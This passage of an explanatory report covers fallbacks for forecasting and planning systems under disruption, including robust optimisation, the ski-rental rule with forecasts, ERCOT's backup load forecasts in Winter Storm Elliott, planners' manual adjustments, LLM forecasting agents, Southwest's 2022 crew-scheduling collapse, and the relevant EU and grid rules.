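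Knowing what kind of shift to expect helps avoid both problems. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that a general worst-case set must be very large to include a big shift, which makes the plan overcautious. If the planner knows that only the inputs will change, a narrower set is enough. Before a cold snap, for instance, a grid operator could consider many colder temperatures without also preparing for a collapse in demand. But if heating demand also responds to cold in a new way, the narrower set would not cover the resulting demand.

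Li and colleagues compare this worst-case method with robust satisficing, in which the planner accepts a somewhat higher cost in normal conditions so that the cost rises as slowly as possible when conditions depart from normal. The worst-case method works better when the planner knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing can do better when the planner knows the direction but badly underestimates the size, as may happen in panic buying. In a simulated network of warehouses facing higher demand, both methods led the planner to buy more stock in advance and rely less on emergency orders and transfers. Robust satisficing was cheaper when advance stock cost little and the planner had greatly underestimated the rise in demand.

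Some planners combine robust planning with conformal prediction, using past forecast errors to decide which demand paths are plausible. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) does this for a week of deliveries to shops. Its calibration and test data come from different combinations of shop and product over the same seven days, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a following week in which demand changes everywhere. Similarly, robust training of neural route planners did not reliably help with changes outside the problems they were trained on.

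### Renting or chartering when nobody knows how long it will last

Other decisions depend on how long a disruption will last. Suppose a bridge closes and a delivery firm needs an extra truck. It can rent one by the day or charter one for the rest of the season at the price of 20 days' rent. If the closure lasts less than 20 days, renting throughout is cheapest. Otherwise, chartering on the first day is cheapest.

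Without a forecast, the firm can rent for 19 days and charter on the 20th. It then never pays more than twice the lowest possible cost, and no fixed rule can guarantee better. With a forecast, it could choose the option that would be cheapest if the forecast were right. But if the forecast is five days and the closure lasts 100, the firm pays 100 days' rent instead of 20.

Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a paper first presented in 2018, use the forecast to change the date of the purchase instead of trusting it completely. Let b be the price of the charter in days of rent, and let λ be a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller the more the firm trusts the forecast. The rule is:

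- if the forecast is b days or longer, charter on day λb
- if the forecast is shorter, charter on day b/λ, if the closure lasts that long

Both days are rounded up. The cost is at most 1 + λ times the lowest possible if the forecast is exactly right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times the lowest possible however wrong it is. At λ = 0.5, these limits are 1.5 and 3.

The table applies the rule to the delivery firm, which would charter on day 10 if the forecast is long or on day 40 if it is short. Costs are in days of rent.

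| Forecast | Closure lasts | Lowest possible | Trust the forecast | Ignore the forecast | Rule with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 100 days | 20 | 20 | 39 | 29 |
| Long | 10 days | 10 | 20 | 10 | 29 |
| Short | 10 days | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Short | 100 days | 20 | 100 | 39 | 59 |

In the second row, the rule costs more than either alternative because the closure ends on the day the firm charters. The guarantee covers worst cases like this. Compared with ignoring the forecast, the rule lowers the limit from 2 to 1.5 if the forecast is right but raises it to 3 if it is wrong. Judged by those limits alone, the rule is better than ignoring the forecast only if the forecast is right more than two-thirds of the time.

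Choosing the charter date partly at random improves the guarantees, because no single closure length is then the worst for every date. With λ = 0.5 and a charter price of 20 days' rent, the limits on the average cost become about 1.27 and 2.9. Later work, including *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026), extends the problem to forecasts given as probability distributions.

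### Which of these methods do operators use?

Safety stocks and power reserves are routine, and MISO and the Southwest Power Pool already base some of their reserves on estimated ranges of error. Conformal prediction has had some practical use. *The Washington Post* used a non-adaptive version to predict county votes on election night in 2020, according to Gibbs and Candès. *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Order Fulfillment Time Forecasting* (2025) reports that an industrial partner was developing and testing conformal forecasts alongside its existing system, along with a rule that weighs the consequences of early and late estimates.

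The evidence here for distributionally robust planning and algorithms with predictions consists of proofs and experiments, not records of how a business or a grid fared in a disruption. Delivery firms may well follow something like the truck rule informally, by renting for a few weeks before they sign a longer contract. But the rule's guarantee assumes the charter will still be available at the same price on day 10 or day 40. After a bridge closes, other firms want trucks too, and waiting could cost more than the formula allows.

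## What do operators fall back on, and how well does it work?

A safety margin gives little protection against an error several times its size. Operators then need a fallback, a method or person that takes over when they no longer trust the main model. The table lists five common fallbacks.

| Fallback | Who decides | Signal | What has to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second vendor's forecast | Forecasting staff | The main forecast is missing or looks wrong | A tested program with its own live data, ideally from another weather provider |
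| A simple rule, such as last week's value | Forecasting staff | The main model has recently done worse than the rule | Clean recent records and a correct calendar |
| A classical solver | The dispatcher | The main plan is late, invalid or too long | Current orders, road closures and vehicle positions |
| Manual adjustment | A planner | The planner knows of an event that the model doesn't | Time, authority and a record of past adjustments |
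| Rationing or suspended service | The control room or senior managers | Reserves fall below a limit, or a backlog keeps growing | An agreed order of cuts and a plan for restarting |

An alarm can prompt any of these switches, but a person should usually confirm the switch, because a very unusual forecast may be right during a storm. The fallback also has to be immune to whatever made the main model fail, which is harder than adding a second program.

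### ERCOT's backup forecast

ERCOT normally relied on load models it had built with Itron software, and it kept two outside vendors' models as backups. An upgrade to the Itron software went live on December 6, 2022, sixteen days before Winter Storm Elliott reached Texas. According to S&P Global, the upgrade was meant to improve forecasts in extreme weather and let staff choose among all the available raw weather models.

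It also changed how the software handled holidays. According to ERCOT, it caused the software to count holiday reductions twice, which led staff to switch to the outside forecasts. For example, if a holiday normally lowers a 70,000 MW peak by 3,000 MW, a model with that fault would forecast 64,000 MW instead of 67,000 MW.

The outside forecasts were also too low. Calvin Opheim, an ERCOT forecaster, said in a presentation that the backup system, from General Electric, could use only one weather provider and had larger errors than working Itron models would have had. ERCOT's storm report describes the backups as less sophisticated than ERCOT's own models but better than the versions with the holiday error. The two statements are compatible, but neither includes figures for the difference.

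Frank Monforte, Itron's director of forecasting solutions, denied a software fault and said he understood that ERCOT had chosen other forecasts because it hadn't been able to test the enhancements thoroughly. General Electric said it was confident in its software and was helping ERCOT configure it properly. Both accounts of the holiday problem could be partly right, since a new holiday feature might work as designed and still count the holiday twice if the customer's models already allowed for it. Testing the upgrade on data from a past Christmas before it went live would probably have exposed the problem either way.

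Judging by ERCOT's own figures, the upgrade seems to have played a smaller role in its forecast errors than ERCOT says. ERCOT calls it the main reason, but the double-counting affected the forecasts for December 23 and 24, and the largest day-ahead miss, 8%, came on December 22, when the cold front arrived early. For December 24, after the switch, the day-ahead forecast was 64,614 MW against an actual peak of 65,570 MW, only 1.5% too low.

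A backup helps much less if it fails for the same reasons as the main model. Suppose each of two models is badly wrong on one day in 50. If their failures are unrelated, both fail on one day in 2,500, or about once in seven years. If half of the main model's failures come from a weather forecast that the backup also uses, both fail on at least one day in 100, or three or four times a year. In *Review of Winter Storm Elliott*, Woodfin (2023) told ERCOT's board that the national weather models had underestimated the cold and that past data included few records of demand at such temperatures without blackouts. A second vendor's forecast could easily have had both problems.

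Woodfin, who ran ERCOT's system operations, also said the low forecasts had no effect on reliability because staff had prepared for more demand than the models projected. ERCOT's meteorologists also warned that the usual wind and solar forecasts might be too high, so staff switched to the most conservative versions on December 22. They switched back on December 24, after the highest peaks had passed. The conservative wind forecast turned out too low, while the usual one would have been slightly too high during the evening peak. The switch may have made ERCOT's wind accuracy for the storm look worse, but underestimating supply was safer than overestimating it.

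After the storm, ERCOT listed four changes:

- buy a new external load forecast
- develop load models specifically for extreme cold
- buy more raw weather models
- test software upgrades on holidays and other unusual days

The first and third should make the backup less dependent on a single source of weather data. It is less clear how well ERCOT's forecasts now handle extreme cold. Days before Winter Storm Heather in January 2024, they predicted a peak of 85.5 GW, far above the winter record, and some electricity prices for the coming days rose above $500 per megawatt-hour. Bennitt (2025), in *Concerns over Winter Storm Heather in ERCOT Nullified*, attributes the lack of strain on the grid to a major forecast miss, few plant failures and customers' cuts in demand. Bennitt's article promotes a competing forecast, and one storm isn't enough to tell whether the new models caused the error.

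### Simple rules and classical solvers

The simplest backup forecast is the value from the same hour last week. It needs no weather data or complicated software, so in an ordinary week it would have avoided ERCOT's holiday error. In a cold snap, though, it could be dangerously low. Suppose load was 50,000 MW last Thursday and will be 65,000 MW this Thursday. A learned model that extrapolates badly might forecast 60,000 MW, which is 8% too low, but last week's value would be 23% too low.

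Staff can adjust the rule for the weather. If this Thursday will be 12°F colder and each degree normally adds 1,000 MW, the adjusted forecast is 62,000 MW. That is better than the learned model's forecast in this example, but it assumes that demand responds to extreme cold in the usual way. Load models fail in record cold because they make the same assumption.

A simple rule is therefore more useful for catching a broken program than for forecasting an unprecedented day. In Iyer and Dabbeeru's retail tests, one foundation model's error score on painkillers was about ten times that of a rule that repeated past sales. A retailer that ran both forecasts every day would have seen the difference quickly. Simple rules can also be more accurate under particular conditions, as a historical average was on San Diego weekends. The usual accuracy figures don't help much in choosing a backup, since a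 backup only has to be better on the days when the main model fails.

For delivery routes, a classical solver is a much stronger backup. The solver HGS plans routes for 100 customers in under a second, so a depot could plan every round with both HGS and the neural solver, then use the shorter valid plan. That plan would never be longer than the one from HGS, and the firm would still have a plan if the neural solver ran out of memory. A driver who lost both programs could always go to the nearest unvisited stop, but the route would be noticeably longer.

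A classical solver can't repair bad data, though. If the data shows a closed bridge as open, both programs may send a van over it. The backup also has to be able to plan routes from midday, with half-empty vans scattered around the city, and a firm can check that only by practising the switch. These results come from benchmarks, which don't show how well dispatchers manage the switch during a real closure.

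### How good are people's adjustments?

There is far more evidence about adjusting forecasts by hand than about the other fallbacks, because people do it all the time. Most of it comes from ordinary business. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies based in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. On average, staff changed 75% of their software's forecasts. At the three companies other than the retailer, the changes reduced the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) by 3.6 percentage points.

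Large adjustments helped most. Fildes and Goodwin's explanation is that a large change takes nerve, so planners make one only when they have good information. Many small changes were just tinkering, and Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, found in the same data that small adjustments often made forecasts worse.

Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones. Outside the retailer, over a third of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction. For example, a planner might raise a forecast from 600 units to 650, and customers then buy 580. If the companies had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, the improvement would have been more than 20 percentage points instead of 3.6.

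Part of that gap may come from MAPE's heavier penalty for forecasts that are too high, but the penalty doesn't explain why so many upward changes went the wrong way. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, especially about promotions. A storm or a rush of panic buying requires upward adjustments, which have the worse record, but these would also be large and based on specific information, and adjustments like that have the better record. We can't tell from the averages which matters more.

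The retailer's upward adjustments raised its MAPE from 32% to 65%. But its planners were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage rather than how much customers would buy, and they called both figures forecasts. Someone who mistook the stock estimate for expected demand might add a second margin, as can happen with a load forecast that already includes one.

Planners' adjustments do no better in later studies. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products, and there was little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for planners' usual bias helped.

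KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* describes a study of 30 million forecasts that an AI system made for a European grocery chain. Planners changed about 5% of them, and half of the changes helped. They often corrected for weather or discounts that the system had already taken into account. When they had information the system lacked, such as a local event or a competitor's plans, the chance of an improvement rose above 70%.

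Forecast accuracy is also an incomplete test of an override. In a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* compared full automation with a system in which merchants could change the forecasts that fed an ordering program. Profit was 4.92% higher on average when merchants could intervene. The study also found that more accurate forecasts didn't necessarily mean higher profits. A merchant may sensibly concentrate on the few products where a shortage would be expensive.

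### Overrides during a disruption

None of these averages separates disruptions from ordinary weeks, and there is little direct evidence about disruptions. EDF's staff had to correct their load forecasts by hand during the first French lockdown. PJM's staff improved one forecast during Winter Storm Elliott and made another worse. In the electricity forecasting contest of early 2021, the winners' interventions slightly increased their error.

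People may also overreact after a visible failure. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) ran two laboratory experiments and studied about 575,000 observations from a retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. Planners corrected errors from both kinds of system, but they made larger corrections to poor AI forecasts than to equally poor traditional ones. They made smaller adjustments as a system improved.

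Reacting strongly to a change in demand helps if the change lasts, but after a passing storm it leaves the shop with too much stock. McKinley and colleagues advise planners to step in only when they know of a special event the system has missed, such as a supplier's strike or severe weather.

A company can learn which overrides work only if it keeps the original forecasts. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting drug sales, stores the baseline, machine, adjusted and published versions. The value of each step is then

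value added = error before the step − error after it.

Suppose the machine forecasts 100 units, a planner raises the forecast to 130, and customers want 120. The planner has reduced the error from 20 units to 10. Comparing planners takes more care, because managers may give the best planner the products that are hardest to forecast.

Even good planners run out of time to adjust forecasts. The retailer in Fildes and Goodwin's study had four forecasters for more than 26,000 forecasts a week. They adjusted about 8%, or roughly 520 each, which allows nearly five minutes per adjustment in a 40-hour week. If a lockdown made every forecast doubtful, they would have about 22 seconds for each one, so they would do better to apply one correction to a whole category.

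### Can an AI agent take over?

Language models could check far more forecasts than four people can. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that revises a baseline forecast. The agent may make only certain kinds of change and must support each with evidence. These restrictions are a response to known problems with human adjustments, including bias, overreaction and unrecorded changes.

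*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compares ordering decisions by classical algorithms, language models and people who guide a language model. The language models improved on the classical algorithms by detecting changes in demand, seasonal patterns and supply problems. People improved the results further through the same kind of reasoning. They often departed from the model's orders immediately after a jump in demand, and some told the model to pay attention to recent sales. This supports keeping a person involved during a disruption, but it also suggests that the person and the model could misread the same event because they reason in the same way.

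An automated planner also needs a fallback, and the simplest is to change nothing. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tested language models that planned organisational changes at simulated banks. On average, every model correctly predicted whether each change would raise or lower the outcome, but could be far off on the size of the effect. The models expected an automated voice agent to raise the rate of repeat calls by 0.46 to 0.58 percentage points, but in the simulation it rose by only 0.10.

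One model, Luna, produced plans that cost more than making no change in 43% of its runs. Another model left many banks unchanged, mostly ones where some intervention would have helped, so always doing nothing isn't safe either. A business could require a plan to beat the existing arrangement in a simulation before adopting it. For that check to be useful, the simulation would have to represent the disruption reasonably well. These results also come from banks rather than delivery networks.

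### How Southwest's manual fallback was overwhelmed

Southwest Airlines cancelled about 16,700 flights in late December 2022. The program at the centre of the collapse, which assigned crews to flights, was an optimisation program that searched for a good schedule under fixed rules, not a model trained on past data. The collapse therefore shows what can happen when people have to take over from any automated planner, but it is not evidence that machine learning fails in storms.

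In *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, Southwest's chief operating officer, Watterson (2023), told the US Senate that the disruption began when the weather was worse than forecast. The airline had cancelled some flights in advance, but it then had to cancel almost all flights at Denver and Chicago Midway for one to two days. A quarter of its flight crews were based at those two airports. Crews usually worked three-day assignments, so when a crew couldn't start in Denver, its later flights elsewhere also lacked a crew.

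Murray (2023), the president of Southwest's pilots' union, described the airline's software at the same hearing. One program, built in-house, rearranged aircraft and passengers but took little account of crews. A separate program from GE Aerospace, known at Southwest as SkySolver, was then used to find crews for the flights. The two programs could produce contradictory plans. Murray said other airlines used the GE program during the same storm without trouble, and he blamed Southwest's processes and its patchwork of systems.

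The crew program kept running, but it needed up-to-date information on where crews were and what they were doing, and schedulers had to enter the changes. As last-minute cancellations multiplied, the schedulers fell behind, and without current schedules the program couldn't reassign anyone. Southwest's chief executive later said the program was trying to solve problems that were already in the past.

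Last-minute changes also undo work that schedulers have already done, which can turn a manageable workload into a growing backlog. Suppose cancellations break a crew assignments an hour, the team can repair c an hour, and later cancellations undo a share q of the repairs. The backlog grows whenever

a > c × (1 − q).

A team that can make 300 repairs an hour can keep up with 200 broken assignments an hour if its repairs last. If later cancellations undo half the repairs, only 150 an hour last, and the backlog grows by 50 every hour. Adding staff increases the number of repairs the team can make, but if the new staff work from outdated information, a larger share of repairs may be undone.

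By December 24, the schedulers had told the airline's dispatchers they could not handle any more inquiries. Crews waited on the phone for hours, and some had no hotel rooms. On Christmas Day, hundreds of flights still had no crews even though the weather was improving. Fortune (2022) reported that Watterson described the recovery work as "highly manual" and said adding people alone couldn't fix it. Schedulers were matching crews to flights with pencil and paper, according to Murray.

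On December 26, Southwest decided to cancel two-thirds of its flights from December 27 to 29. This gave it time to move crews and aircraft into place, and it returned to a nearly normal schedule on December 30. In terms of the formula, the cut reduced the number of new problems and the share of repairs that later changes undid.

Watterson called the tactic successful, but Murray said the airline had cancelled flights without checking whether they had crews, which broke even more connections. He said very few of the cancelled flights lacked a captain and first officer. Southwest also flew 517 empty planes to reposition aircraft and crews, some of them on routes where it had just cancelled passenger flights. Both men had an interest in the argument, but both could be right, since the cut may have ended the backlog even though many of the cancelled flights could have gone ahead.

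In October 2021, after thunderstorms in Florida, Southwest cancelled more than 2,200 flights over a long weekend because it could not reassign crews fast enough. After the 2022 collapse, it strengthened a dashboard that alerts managers when operations approach set limits, and it arranged extra staff who can help at the first sign of a backlog. It also began upgrading its crew software to handle mass cancellations. Switching to a fallback earlier may matter most, because schedulers still have time to correct the data while the backlog is small.

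### Rationing and suspended service

Southwest's mass cancellation was a planned suspension of service. Grid operators can similarly disconnect customers as a last resort. They base that decision on measured reserves and voltages, so it still works when the demand forecast is wrong.

Emergency procedures usually escalate in steps. FERC reports that during Winter Storm Elliott, PJM and several other operators declared emergencies without disconnecting anyone. The Tennessee Valley Authority reached the highest alert level on December 23 and cut off customers. Operators also made a small, local cut on the night of December 22, disconnecting 29 MW of demand around Branson, Missouri, because voltages there were too low. They restored it within two hours.

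High prices can lead customers to use less electricity before operators have to ration it. Bitcoin mines and data centres registered with ERCOT as flexible customers cut their demand from 1,530 MW to 130 MW at the peak of the storm, most of them once prices passed $70 to $110 per megawatt-hour. This happened without blackouts, but few households or hospitals could do the same.

These measures prevent worse failures, such as an uncontrolled collapse of the grid, but only by leaving people without service. An operator that counts them as ordinary backups overstates how well it is prepared.

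### What the law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, high-risk AI systems include safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It names backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this but does not require them. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs.

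Most of the forecasting and route-planning systems described here probably fall outside these duties. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance gives electricity-demand forecasting as an example of a use that is not high-risk, because other systems handle the core safety functions. It also excludes a forecast of grid imbalances every 15 minutes because the link to any harm is indirect, though it acknowledges that errors could affect grid stability. Some systems that detect anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns are high-risk.

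The Commission similarly classifies a road system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not one that only analyses traffic flow. Its examples don't include navigation apps or delivery planners, but the same reasoning would usually put them outside the high-risk class. A shop's ordering model can create a feedback loop when low forecasts lead to low sales, but shops aren't on the list of critical infrastructure.

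These examples accompany draft guidelines that the Commission published for consultation on May 19, 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The exclusion of demand forecasting also depends on a separate safety system, so it might no longer apply if a grid operator let a forecast control power plants without one.

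The duties have not taken effect yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to ERTICO, a European transport-technology partnership. The law postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament. It also narrows the meaning of "safety component" from August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

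The binding reliability standards for North American grid operators don't set a maximum load-forecast error. The operations-planning standard, TOP-002, requires operators to plan for the next day's expected demand and reserves, and its newer version adds a method for forecasting five days ahead in extreme cold. The other cold-weather standards listed by Texas RE, the regional reliability body, cover emergency operations and preparing power plants. Alison Silverstein, a consultant formerly at FERC, told S&P Global in 2023 that the industry had no standard for forecast accuracy and should have one. An operator that meets its planning and emergency duties can therefore misforecast peak demand by 10% without breaking a rule on accuracy.

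A fixed limit on forecast errors might be hard to write. If regulators penalised every error above 3%, an operator would have less reason to forecast high before a storm, when caution is most useful. Regulators could instead require operators to test their backups on past storms and publish the largest errors.

Regulators can also penalise a company for what happens to its customers. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) announced a penalty 30 times larger than any the department had previously imposed for consumer-protection violations, and reported that the airline's payments to passengers exceeded $600 million. The department's *Consent Order* (2025) records that Southwest owed $35 million of the penalty to the US Treasury in three instalments, and that the department amended the order in December 2025.
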